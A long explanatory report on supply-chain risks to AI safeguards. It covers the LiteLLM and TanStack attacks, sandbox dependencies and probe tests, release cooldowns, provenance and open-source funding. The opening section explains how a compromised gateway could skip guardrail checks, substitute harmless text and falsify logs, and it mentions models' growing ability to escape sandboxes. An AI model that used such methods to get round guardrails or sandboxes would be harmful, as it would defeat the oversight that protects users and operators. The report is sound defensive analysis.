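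There is no public evidence that anyone altered a guardrail in either attack. LiteLLM and outside analysts describe code that stole credentials and could bring in more malware. The attackers in March and October seem to have shown no interest in what the victims' models were allowed to do.

They could have tampered with the checks, however. Both March versions had malicious code in the file that runs the gateway's server. Because the gateway calls each guardrail and acts on the result, someone who controls the gateway can skip the check, submit harmless text in place of the real request or ignore the result. The attacker could also falsify the logs to show that the request passed. Using a guardrail on another company's server would not help, since the compromised gateway would still control what was sent there.

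The October version installed a backdoor, which an attacker could have used to make further changes on a particular victim's gateway. Those changes would not appear in the package that researchers examined. A company that ran version 1.107.0 therefore has good reason to rebuild the gateway from a clean copy and replace its keys before trusting the guardrails again.

A victim would also find an altered guardrail much harder to notice than a stolen key. Stolen keys eventually lead to strange charges or logins from unfamiliar places. A guardrail that approves everything looks the same as one that has received only harmless requests, unless someone regularly sends it test messages it should block.

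The damage could extend to safeguards that do not use the gateway. According to Martin, Microsoft found that the October malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. Presidio, the personal-data checker, is written in Python, so if a company had installed it in the same Python environment as LiteLLM, starting Presidio would probably have started the malware too. Nobody could find this common-cause failure by reading Presidio's list of dependencies.

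Other companies could have received LiteLLM without choosing it, for example through the Guardrails AI library. A developer who installed a guardrail library that morning could have received the malware with it. The LiteLLM team warned in March that agent frameworks and similar tools might have installed the malicious versions automatically.

### The May attack that reached OpenAI

On 11 May, the security company Aikido discovered malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, part of a separate campaign that researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud. One of the PyPI packages was the official Python library for sending requests to the models of Mistral, a leading French AI developer. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly, without that library.

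The affected npm packages included TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the malware reached two employees' computers, accessed some of the internal code repositories those employees could use, and stole a limited number of credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data, changed its software or misused the stolen credentials.

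The repositories also contained certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its applications. These certificates let a computer confirm that a program came from OpenAI, so someone who stole one could try to distribute a fake version of Codex with the sandbox removed. OpenAI did not report that anyone had done this, but it replaced the certificates as a precaution and told Mac users to update their applications, including Codex, by 12 June.

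OpenAI gave users about a month before cancelling the old certificate, because cancelling it immediately might have caused macOS to block people from installing or opening genuine applications signed with it. In the meantime, OpenAI blocked new notarisations, which are separate approvals from Apple that Macs check for before opening downloaded software. A fake application would have lacked that approval, so most users were still protected.

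After an earlier incident involving Axios, another popular JavaScript library, OpenAI began setting its package managers to refuse very new releases. It was introducing this setting in stages, and the two affected computers did not have it yet. OpenAI says the setting would have stopped them from downloading the malicious package.

### How often does this happen?

Martin's October article describes the second supply-chain compromise of LiteLLM in 2026, about seven months after the first. Between the two, the May campaign affected both TanStack and Mistral's library. These incidents show that such attacks are no longer rare for popular AI software, but they do not give a general rate, since they are known only because they succeeded and someone noticed.

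The risk for any one package is probably small, since registries contain millions of them, but it adds up for a product with many dependencies. If each package independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a malicious release in a given year, a tool with 25 dependencies would have about a 0.25% chance of at least one that year, and a product with 1,000 would have about a 9.5% chance.

The May campaign involved 170 packages, so attacks on different packages are not independent. Attackers also prefer popular packages and those that handle valuable keys, so an average across packages would greatly understate the risk to a gateway like LiteLLM.

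## What can AI developers do to depend less, or more safely?

AI developers can't avoid outside components, but they can choose which ones to rely on and how quickly to accept changes to them. Most of the options require staff time more than money, and several protect against one kind of failure by making another more likely.

### Listing what each safeguard needs

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, usually with each one's name, version and supplier. Tools can generate most of it automatically. When maintainers announce a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs to find which products contain it.

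An ordinary SBOM covers what a company ships, so the one for a coding agent could easily leave out the kernel and the copy of bubblewrap that a user installed from Ubuntu. It also gives no hint of what each component is for. A developer can add both kinds of information, since CycloneDX, one of the two main SBOM formats, allows custom fields. For Claude Code on Linux, part of the extended list might look like this:

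| Component | Safeguard that needs it | Where it comes from | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| bubblewrap | Sandbox | Linux distribution | Commands run without a sandbox by default |
| Seccomp filter | Blocking of local sockets | npm | The sandbox runs, but sockets stay open |
| AppArmor exception | Sandbox on Ubuntu 24.04 and later | The user or administrator | Bubblewrap can't build the sandbox |
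| Review server | Auto mode | Anthropic | The action does not run |

No tool can fill in the last column, so someone has to write it and keep it current. Even a careful list of dependencies would have missed the route from LiteLLM's October malware to Presidio, so it also helps to record which programs run together.

### Testing the boundary

A component can be installed and still not work. Claude Code's startup check looks for missing packages, but on Ubuntu 24.04 bubblewrap can be present and unable to build a sandbox.

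Anthropic describes a manual test of the sandbox in its documentation. The user asks Claude to run several commands, including one that tries to create a file called `sandbox-probe` in the home folder. That command should normally fail. Typing it at Claude Code's `!` prompt doesn't test the sandbox, because commands entered there usually run outside it. If Claude offers to retry the failed command outside the sandbox, the user should decline.

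Few people will repeat this test after every system update, so a program should run it. Crabbox's *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider* describes a simple version for MXC, Microsoft's containment system for agents, in which a `doctor` command launches a harmless sandbox to check whether it works. A fuller test would send several probes through the same route as the agent's commands.

| Probe | Expected result | What another result would suggest |
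|---|---|---|
| Write a file in the project folder | Succeeds | Commands aren't running properly |
| Write a file in the home folder | Refused | The file limits are missing |
| Add a script to `.git/hooks` | Refused | The protected paths are missing |
| Connect directly to an outside server | Refused | The network isolation is missing |
| Request an unapproved host through the proxy | Refused | The proxy isn't applying its list |
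| Open a local socket | Refused | The seccomp filter is missing |

When developers test a sandbox, they can include an action it should allow, which is easy to leave out. On macOS 26, a strict Seatbelt profile made zsh quit before it ran anything. Every forbidden action would have failed for that reason, so the sandbox would have passed a test that tried only forbidden actions.

These probes take seconds, so an agent can run them at startup and after any update to the operating system or the sandbox. A network probe would probably also have detected the open internet connection in Irregular's cybersecurity tests.

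Probes find only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Versions of bubblewrap with the August 2026 flaw could have passed all six probes, because an attacker needed a specially prepared link to exploit it. A tampered component could also behave normally during the test. If a failed probe only prints a warning, an agent working overnight will keep running without its sandbox.

### Pinning and vendoring

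Pinning a dependency means specifying its exact version, so developers get a new release only when they choose to install it. The attack on Trivy showed that a version label alone is not enough, so a pin should include a fingerprint of the file or source code. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the contents.

Vendoring means keeping a copy of the dependency's source code in one's own project. The copy stays available if the original project disappears, and the developer can repair it without waiting for anyone.

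OpenAI copied bubblewrap's source code into Codex on 2 February 2026. The change added 11,261 lines across 57 files, according to OpenAI's *feat(linux-sandbox): vendor bubblewrap and wire it with FFI (#10413)*. OpenAI set Codex up to compile the copied code but left using it for a later change, so that it could make the move in two safer steps. It also fixed a small compiler warning in the copy. Local edits like this fix are convenient, but each one makes it slightly harder to bring in later versions from upstream.

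OpenAI's original copy of bubblewrap predates version 0.12.0, so it contained the flaw that McVittie announced in August. OpenAI has to fix that copy itself, but Codex uses it only when the computer has no bubblewrap installed. If the installed version is too old to support an option Codex normally uses, Codex works around the missing option and still uses the installed version. Users who have bubblewrap installed therefore depend on their Linux distribution for fixes, and a user with an out-of-date system may have a less secure sandbox than one who never installed bubblewrap.

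Neither method works for components that the developer can't copy. OpenAI can't pin the macOS kernel, and no researcher could keep an old version of Perspective API.

### Waiting before adopting a release

Many package managers can now ignore any release younger than a chosen age, a feature often called a cooldown.

Suppose a safeguard uses version 1.0 of a library. On 3 March, attackers publish a malicious version 1.1, which the registry removes two hours later. On 11 March, the maintainers announce a serious flaw in version 1.0 and release version 1.2 to fix it. Attackers begin exploiting the flaw on 13 March.

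| Update policy | Malicious version 1.1 | Date version 1.2 arrives | Days open to attack through the known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install every release at once | Installed if an update runs in those two hours | 11 March | 0 |
| Wait seven days | Avoided | 18 March | 5 |
| Stay pinned and review on the first of each month | Avoided | 1 April | 19 |
| Wait seven days, except for security fixes | Avoided | 11 March | 0 |

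The last policy is the best here. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, similarly waits three days by default before proposing a new release, but it proposes security updates immediately. This exception depends on somebody identifying the release as a security fix. If the maintainers repair a flaw without announcing it, the fix waits like any other release.

There is reasonable evidence that waiting briefly before installing new package releases helps. According to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had an attack window of less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which a delay could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. It also describes a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages,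 which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were online for about two hours.

These samples include only attacks that somebody noticed, so they probably make detection look faster than it is.

Waiting before installing a new release protects against any malicious release that someone exposes during the wait, however the attacker published it. LiteLLM's malicious October release came through the project's own hijacked pipeline, and a three-day wait would still have avoided it. GitHub warns that a delay does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system, but this slightly overstates the problem with build systems.

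*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers, and that if everyone waited seven days, nobody would be infected early enough to raise the alarm. This is partly right, since the user who discovered LiteLLM's March malware had installed it himself. But security companies also scan new packages without waiting for someone to be infected, and a delay gives them time to do so. A developer who worries about fairness could install new releases immediately on an isolated test machine and report anything suspicious.

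Debian already delays new packages by putting them in its "unstable" collection first and normally moving them to "testing" after two to ten days. Its stable version has a separate process. Packages from npm and PyPI are available worldwide within seconds, but npm, pip and uv (a faster alternative to pip) all now support cooldowns, so a developer could apply one to sandbox-runtime or Presidio. Developers also need to check for exceptions. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, delays automatic extension updates by two hours, but *Package managers need to cool down* notes that extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI skip this delay.

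### Proving where a release came from

Several newer systems let users check the origin of a package.

Presidio already uses trusted publishing, in which the registry gives a named build process a token that expires within minutes. If LiteLLM had done the same, the attackers in March would have found no long-lived publishing credentials to steal, although the hijacked scanner might still have been able to request a token.

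To sign a file with Sigstore, a person or build process proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. Users can check which identity signed a release, and maintainers can spot signatures they didn't make.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for building software securely. It centres on provenance, a record of which source code went into a release and which process built it. At level 1 of its build standard, the record only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At level 3, the service must also keep the signing key away from the project's own build steps, so that a hijacked scanner, for example, can't forge the record.

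A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code in the same environment gets an identical file. If independent people do this and their files match the published one, they have good evidence that the build machine did not insert anything. Somebody has to do the comparison, and developers may first have to remove many small differences, such as timestamps that the compiler adds.

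| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | The upload came from the approved build process | Whether someone hijacked that process |
| Sigstore | A particular identity signed this file | Whether that identity was acting honestly |
| SLSA provenance | This process built the file from this source | Whether the source is safe |
| Reproducible build | The file matches the source | Whether the source is safe |

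None of these methods would stop a malicious release by an authorised maintainer. Jia Tan could have put the xz backdoor in the public source code and started the official build. The release would then have had a valid signature and accurate provenance, and other people could have reproduced it exactly. An outsider who controls the official pipeline can obtain the same signature and provenance. Reproducing the build may expose code that the pipeline added secretly, but an attacker who also controls the repository can put the code there instead.

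Requiring a second person to review each change would make it harder for a dishonest maintainer to introduce a harmful one, but not for someone who has stolen two engineers' tokens, as LiteLLM's October attacker had.

### Adding a layer or writing one's own

A second layer helps most when it shares as few components as possible with the first. For example, running Claude Code's sandbox inside a virtual machine protects better against a kernel flaw than running it inside an ordinary container. Claude Cowork adds a seccomp filter and a list of allowed network hosts to its virtual machine, according to Holmwood.

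A virtual machine uses extra memory and makes it harder to share files with the user's other tools. Developers are often tempted to solve this by sharing whole folders, but the virtual machine does not protect any shared folder that the agent can change.

A developer could also write a replacement. This gives the developer full control over changes, but also means finding and fixing every flaw without help from other users. Given Anthropic's experience with its own proxy, rewriting a whole sandbox is a poor idea for most companies. Replacing one small function can be a very good idea, as it was when OpenSSH removed its need for libsystemd.

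### Isolation features built for agents

Microsoft's MXC preview offers two kinds of containment. Process isolation runs generated code inside the user's session with limited access to files and the network. Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows account, away from the user's desktop and clipboard, so administrators can tell the agent's actions from the user's. Microsoft also plans to add small virtual machines for riskier work, citing research on language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes.

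In the preview, however, Microsoft warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently", as quoted in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*. Windows did not yet support lists of forbidden paths, and programs on Linux and macOS could ignore MXC's network proxy. MXC could stop an agent's accident but would be a weak defence against an attacker. Moving to MXC on Linux or macOS would also leave the older dependencies in place.

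Apple's `container` tool could replace Seatbelt for some agents, although it wasn't designed for them. It runs each Linux container on a Mac in its own lightweight virtual machine. The tool reached version 1.0 on 9 June 2026, and every earlier release had included breaking changes, according to Cloud Native Now's *Apple Ships Stable 1.0 of its Native Container Tool for macOS*. Apple presents its newer "container machines", which keep their files between sessions, as a way to develop software for several platforms.

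Unlike Seatbelt's profile language, this tool is public and documented. But the agent has to work in Linux, which rules out building and testing most Mac applications. Container machines also share the user's code repositories and settings files with the Mac, as *Container Machines* explains. If the agent can change a shared shell startup file, commands it adds could later run on the Mac. An ordinary container with only the project folder attached would be safer.

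On servers, the Kubernetes project's Agent Sandbox still relies on gVisor or another runtime for isolation. All three groups have reduced the work left to an AI developer, but none has yet produced an agent sandbox without general-purpose components. It's hard to see how anyone could, since even a new sandbox needs a kernel or a hypervisor.

### Buying the supplier

An AI company can also buy the organisation that maintains a component. In December 2025, Anthropic bought the company behind Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a Bun executable, and Bun's developers wrote in their announcement, "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks". Bun therefore runs the code that decides whether a command goes into the sandbox.

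Bun had raised $26 million from investors but had no revenue. It promised outside users that it would stay open source under the permissive MIT licence, that the same team would keep working on it in public, and that it would still aim to replace Node.js, the most common program of this kind. Anthropic repeated the licence promise and said it would keep investing in Bun for all JavaScript developers.

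Within months, Bun's developers had used Claude to translate the project from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), who founded Bun, discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he and the rest of the team now work at Anthropic. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code in July and found Bun 1.4.0, while the latest regular public release was still 1.3.14, from May. Bun also made the Rust version available as a test release.

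None of this broke Bun's promises, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch. But Anthropic's product received the new version before Bun's ordinary users did. According to Bun's announcement, those users include the competing coding agents OpenCode and FactoryAI. They now depend on a rival's priorities, though the licence lets them maintain their own copy of Bun.

Buying Bun did not end Anthropic's dependence on outsiders either. Bun uses JavaScriptCore, the JavaScript engine from Apple's WebKit project.

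OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Astral, which makes uv and other widely used Python tools. It "plans to support" Astral's open-source products after the deal closes. Astral's founder, Charlie Marsh, went further, promising in Astral's announcement to keep building in the open for the broader Python community. Willison noticed that OpenAI's announcement put more emphasis on improving Codex. The deal needed regulatory approval, and Astral's *High-performance Python tooling* still describes the company as about "to join OpenAI".

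In *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a discussion on the Python developers' forum, one participant compared Astral's work to other corporate investments in Python. The participant argued that such support is useful while it lasts and that nobody should be angry when it ends. That is a sensible way to treat these promises, since neither company set a minimum period of support.

OpenAI continued this approach in November, when it announced that it would buy Pierre, whose open-source libraries the Codex app already used to display files and changes. These purchases mostly strengthen the companies' coding products. None of them provides more help to bubblewrap or socat, which a company could probably support for far less than the price of an acquisition.

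### Matching the options to the failures

The cheapest sensible combination for a small team is probably an inventory, automatic probes, and a short release delay with an exception for security fixes. A company that runs agents unattended has good reason to add a virtual machine.

| Option | Feature changed or withdrawn | Neglect | Takeover from inside | Stolen release credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
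| Inventory | Shows which safeguards to check | Shows which small projects need attention | Speeds up the response | Speeds up the response |
| Boundary probes | Yes, if a boundary disappears | Finds breakage, but rarely unfixed flaws | Only if the boundary visibly fails | Only if the boundary visibly fails |
| Pinning | Postpones the change, where pinning is possible | Makes it worse if nobody updates | Until the next update | Until the next update |
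| Vendoring | Keeps the old version available | Allows the developer to make repairs | Until the next import of code | Until the next import of code |
| Release delay | A few days' notice | No, and it can delay fixes | Only if someone notices in time | Usually |
| Provenance and trusted publishing | No | No | Rarely | Yes for direct uploads, no for a hijacked pipeline |
| Reproducible builds | No | No | Only if the code is missing from the public source | Only if the code is missing from the public source |
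| A second, different layer | Yes, while the other layer works | Yes, while the other layer works | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Writing one's own | Yes | Makes upkeep the developer's job | Moves the risk to the developer's staff | Moves the risk to the developer's credentials |
| Features built for agents | Makes a harmful change less likely | Helps if the supplier stays committed | No | No |
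| Acquisition | Yes, for the buyer | Yes, while the buyer keeps paying | Only through better staff controls | Only through better security |

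## Who should pay for the maintenance?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all use bubblewrap on Linux, so each benefits just as much if another company pays to maintain it. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

Suppose a component needs one full-time maintainer, who costs $300,000 a year and whose work saves each of five companies $200,000 a year. A company that paid the whole salary would lose $100,000 a year, but together the five would save $1 million, a gain of $700,000 after paying the maintainer.

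If the five companies split the $300,000 equally, each would pay $60,000 and be $140,000 better off. Two companies could also fund the work alone, paying $150,000 each and still gaining $50,000 each. But every company would rather pay nothing and keep the full $200,000 benefit while others cover the cost. An open-source licence lets everyone use the result, so the companies that pay can't exclude the others. If all five wait for somebody else to start, the component gets no maintainer.

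### Varian's model of free riding

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian worked out who contributes effort when a system's reliability depends on several people. Each participant gains a value *v* if the system works and bears a cost *c* per unit of effort. Extra effort always makes the system more reliable, but each unit helps less than the one before. Participants stop when another unit would cost them more than it is worth to them, ignoring its value to everyone else.

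The result depends on how the separate efforts combine, which Varian illustrates with the walls of a city.

| Case | Example | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | One wall, as strong as all the builders' work added together | The participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all of it |
| Weakest link | One wall of uneven height, which attackers cross at the lowest point | Everyone does at most as much as the participant with the lowest ratio |
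| Best effort | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | The participant with the highest ratio does all of it |

A made-up example shows how large the shortfall can be in the total-effort case. Suppose *X* units of effort keep a component secure for a year with probability 1 − e^(−*X*), and each unit costs $100,000. A secure component is worth $200,000 to each of five companies. A company that considers only its own benefit stops when 200,000 × e^(−*X*) = 100,000, which gives the component a 50% chance of staying secure. The other companies add nothing, because another unit isn't worth its cost to them either. If the companies counted the benefit to all five, they would continue until the probability reached 90%.

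With 50 companies, the best level would rise to 99%, but the actual level would stay at 50%. A component can therefore become far more important to the world without anyone doing more work on it.

The company with the most to gain from a repair may not be the best one to make it. If the company would need a week for a repair that bubblewrap's own maintainers could make in a day, paying the maintainers would be cheaper.

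Work on bubblewrap mostly fits the total-effort case, since every review and repair improves the same code for all its users. The whole sandbox is closer to the weakest-link case. An attacker who can exploit the kernel doesn't need a flaw in bubblewrap, and one who can publish a malicious release may need neither a kernel exploit nor a bubblewrap flaw. The sandbox's security is therefore limited by the person with the least reason to do more, possibly a volunteer who has never used a coding agent. Anthropic can pay that volunteer or take over some of the chores, but it can't make up for the weak link by hiring more engineers to work on its own wrapper.

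Varian's prediction that one participant does everything is too extreme for the Linux kernel, where many companies employ contributors. It follows from his simple assumptions about costs and benefits, which leave out the pleasure many volunteers take in the work. But the model suggests that donors should look for the most neglected component, which is unlikely to be the most famous.

### Where the money goes now

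In March 2026, Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026). AWS contributed $2.5 million of this. Two of the foundation's programmes manage the money. Alpha-Omega makes grants to software projects and package registries, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) develops shared tools and training.

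The $12.5 million is mainly meant to help maintainers deal with the flood of security reports that AI tools produce. Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* sets a target of helping at least 10,000 critical projects use AI to find and fix flaws. Divided equally, the money would come to $1,250 per project, so most projects can expect tools and advice instead of a salary. At $300,000 each, the same money would employ about 41 maintainers for a year.

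Alpha-Omega paid out over $7 million in 2025. Its three largest uses were:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Security engineers at major open-source foundations | Over $3.5 million |
| Package registries | $1.75 million |
| More than 60 security audits | $1.25 million |

In April 2026, Anthropic also began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to its strongest models for cybersecurity so that they can repair important software before attackers have similar models. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It also donated $2.5 million in cash to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used server programs.

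In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in Claude credits for groups that help maintainers secure their software. A project can use credits to scan its code or draft a patch, but not to pay the person who has to review that patch.

Adding up the amounts in these announcements would count some money twice. Alpha-Omega, which gets its money from the same companies, gave $250,000 to an AI initiative at the Apache Software Foundation, which lists this money next to $1.5 million from Anthropic.

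Germany has the best-known public programme. Since 2022, its Sovereign Tech Agency has paid for work on open-source infrastructure, including some on curl. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, disclosed the curl funding in *EU-STF for funding critical Open Source* (2025), where he backed a proposal for a similar but larger European fund.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is now piloting that fund with a consortium that France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands founded, and the EU pays part of the cost. The agency's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, which was open until 30 November 2026, asked developers which projects matter most and what problems they have. The agency will use the answers to design the pilot and set its priorities.

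In June 2026, the European Commission separately proposed an Open Source Maintenance Instrument to pay for the upkeep and security of essential components. It also wants Europe to be able to continue a project independently if the original maintainers stop. The Commission acknowledges that the €800 million it has allocated to open source in its current budget was not focused on long-term upkeep.

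News reports on the EU's open source strategy often mention €2 billion over seven years. The DropTimes' *EU Open Source Strategy Backs Public Code With Procurement and Maintenance Measures* explains that this is an estimate of what governments and companies together would need to spend on the whole strategy, including training and help for start-ups. Maintainers can't apply for it. Even if all of it were spent, that would be about €286 million a year, roughly 0.1% of the €264 billion that the EU spends annually on mostly American proprietary software and services.

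### Does any of it reach the sandbox?

The March announcements do not name bubblewrap, socat, Landlock or libseccomp (a library that helps programs write seccomp filters) as recipients. The nearest match is a grant to harden the Linux kernel, which Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists among nearly $4.5 million of spending that year. That grant may have helped seccomp and Landlock indirectly. Other donors may have supported the four components with less publicity.

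More money has gone to the delivery chain. AWS reports that the Python Software Foundation used a 2025 grant to improve PyPI's account security and malware detection. These improvements help protect anyone who downloads Presidio or LiteLLM. Anthropic has since promised the foundation $1.5 million over two years.

Bubblewrap would probably qualify for the European pilot, which accepts software from anywhere if it matters to EU countries. Apple's Seatbelt would not, because the survey excludes features that only one vendor's customers use.

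The Commission also plans to list Europe's most exposed dependencies, partly from the software bills of materials that companies have to prepare for their products. It could underestimate bubblewrap's importance, because Anthropic's bill might leave out the copies that Claude Code's users install themselves. Anthropic could correct this by telling the Commission which software its sandbox depends on.

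### The case for each payer

AI companies benefit directly from the maintainers' work and have also added to it. Glasswing's models found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, faster than anyone could patch them, according to TNW (2026). In June, the head of the security company Endor Labs said that developers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months. His company sells help with this problem, but even a much higher patch rate would leave a large backlog.

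Somebody has to repair the flaws that AI companies find, and a company with the money to find thousands of them can afford to help. AI companies can reply that attackers would eventually have found the same flaws, which is a good reason to keep looking for them, but the flaws still need to be repaired.

Paying maintainers directly would also let an AI company ask them to accept a safety mandate. A contract could cover advance notice before they remove a feature, tests of the settings that agents use, and security fixes adapted for older Linux distributions. The maintainers could set a price or refuse.

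Cloud and operating-system companies often have the lowest costs, because they already employ people who know the code. In Varian's total-effort case, the party with the lowest costs should do the work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supported Alpha-Omega before Anthropic and OpenAI joined. Only the supplier can maintain some components, such as Apple's Seatbelt. But these companies put their own products first, and a desktop sandboxing tool may matter little to a business that rents out servers.

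Governments can make everyone contribute through taxes, including the many companies and households that use this software without knowing it. They can also pay for dull work that brings a company no publicity. OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* (2026) argues that Europe's security and competitiveness depend on open-source software. But governments can free-ride too. When Germany pays for work on curl, every other country benefits, which is a good argument for a shared European fund. Taxes are harder to justify for a component that mainly benefits a few rich AI companies.

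A levy on all commercial users would solve the free-rider problem most directly. In the earlier example, each of the five companies would have to pay its $60,000. But it would be difficult to decide who owes how much and which projects should get the money, because companies often don't know what their own products contain.

Voluntary pledges avoid this administration but leave companies free not to pay. In October 2026, Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, pledged $1 million to maintainers, foundations and critical dependencies, according to Linuxiac's *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026). The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asked the EU for two intermediate measures. It wanted public tenders to favour companies that contribute to the projects they depend on, and guidance on making such contributions tax-deductible.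 The Commission adopted neither, according to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI welcomes the European Union’s “Tech Sovereignty” package*.

Another possibility is an endowment, which invests donations and spends only the returns. At a 5% return, it would need $6 million to pay one maintainer $300,000 a year indefinitely. The upfront cost is high, but the maintainer would no longer depend on a sponsor's next budget.

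The AI companies have the strongest reason to pay for maintaining bubblewrap and socat, and two or three of them could do so without waiting for a levy or a European fund. Public money makes more sense for package registries and libraries that nearly everyone uses. The kernel already has many corporate contributors, so the priority there is to add reviewers for the few features that sandboxes need.

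### What grants can't do

Even in the announcement of the $12.5 million, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem" of the pressure that AI tools put on security teams. He expects more from OpenSSF's practical help with sorting reports.

Money doesn't immediately produce people who can review code. A new reviewer has to learn the project, and the maintainers have to teach them and decide whether to trust them. For the first few months, this may take more of the maintainers' time than it saves. Since the xz attack, maintainers also have good reason to be suspicious of a stranger who suddenly offers a lot of help.

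One-off spending also has limits. A grantee quoted in a report by Alpha-Omega (2025) welcomed single audits but wrote that turning them into regular work with maintainers mattered more. The grantee also found that maintainers often ignore automated reports and respond better when a person is involved.

Donors can also influence what a project works on. The March money is meant partly to spread AI security tools, which several of the donors sell. Claude credits can only pay for the use of Claude. The tools may well be useful, but a maintainer who most needs one free day a week has to find other support.

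Public money can come with conditions too. The Python Software Foundation withdrew an application for a US government grant in October 2025 (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*) because it objected to terms that would have restricted its diversity programmes. A fund with many donors makes it harder for any one of them to dictate priorities, although AI companies may all want similar things.

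Some maintainers don't want more work, even if it's paid. Someone with a full-time job and a family may have no free evenings left, with or without a $20,000 grant, and may not want a hobby to become a second job. Nick Wellnhofer's complaint about libxml2 was largely about the hours he spent on security reports. Companies can reduce that work by checking that a flaw is real, looking for duplicates and sending a tested fix with the report.

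The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites in June. Its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and the large cloud companies, fund a shared team that coordinates reports and repairs. If an important package has no active maintainer, the team will act as "maintainer of last resort". This could help a project like socat if its author stopped maintaining it. It is less suitable for a maintainer who is still active but exhausted, as Lasse Collin was at xz, unless that person asks for help.

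### Does funding improve security?

Grants have paid for useful work. According to OpenSSF (2026), audits and similar projects in 2025 led to fixes for 52 vulnerabilities. AWS credits Alpha-Omega's grants with several longer-lasting changes. For example, the Rust Foundation introduced trusted publishing on its package registry, and the FreeBSD Foundation moved its operating system to a version of the encryption library OpenSSL that will receive support until 2030.

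These are the donors' own accounts, and they measure work completed, not attacks prevented. They don't compare the projects with similar ones that received no money, and some of the flaws might have been fixed without it. The totals also differ, though they may be counting different things: OpenSSF reports that Alpha-Omega invested $5.8 million in 14 projects in 2025, while Alpha-Omega reports spending over $7 million.

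If the $1.25 million for audits paid for all 52 fixes, each cost about $24,000. Curl's rewards for outside researchers averaged about $1,150 per confirmed flaw, but that figure leaves out the time curl's developers spent rejecting false reports and making repairs. An audit can include some of this work and may improve a project in other ways.

Finding flaws is also becoming much cheaper. AWS notes that one Claude model found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source projects in an initial round of research, nearly ten times as many as OpenSSF's programmes fixed in a year. Extra money is therefore likely to do more good if spent on repairs and reviews than on more searches.

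Small grants can rescue a project. Hall (2026), in *SparkleShare Finds Funding—and an Unintended Lesson for Open Source*, describes how a grant revived SparkleShare, a struggling file-sharing program, but points out that maintainers first have to find funding. People already short of time are badly placed to search and apply for grants.

Donors could get much better evidence by randomly choosing which projects to fund from a pool of small projects that qualify for support and want it. After two years, they could compare how quickly the funded and unfunded projects fixed serious flaws, and how many active maintainers each had. Giving 40 projects $50,000 each would cost $2 million, less than AWS's share of the March money.

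## Who should be responsible for it, in law and in practice?

European law partly assigns this responsibility, mainly through the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. A company that sells software in the EU will be responsible for the security of the whole product, including parts written by volunteers, who have almost no obligations to the company.

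### The Cyber Resilience Act

Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), most duties fall on the manufacturer, usually the company that sells the product under its own name. Manufacturers must "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties", even if the component is free. They might check that it gets regular security updates, look for it in public databases of known flaws or run extra tests. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the maintainer, deal with the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written. Manufacturers must keep handling flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to stop using the product sooner.

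These duties begin on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report serious problems since 11 September 2026. They have 24 hours to warn the authorities after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. A fuller report is due within 72 hours. The reporting duty applies to products already on sale as well as new ones.

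Fines for manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) notes that the Act's article on penalties appears to take effect only in December 2027, 15 months after reporting began.

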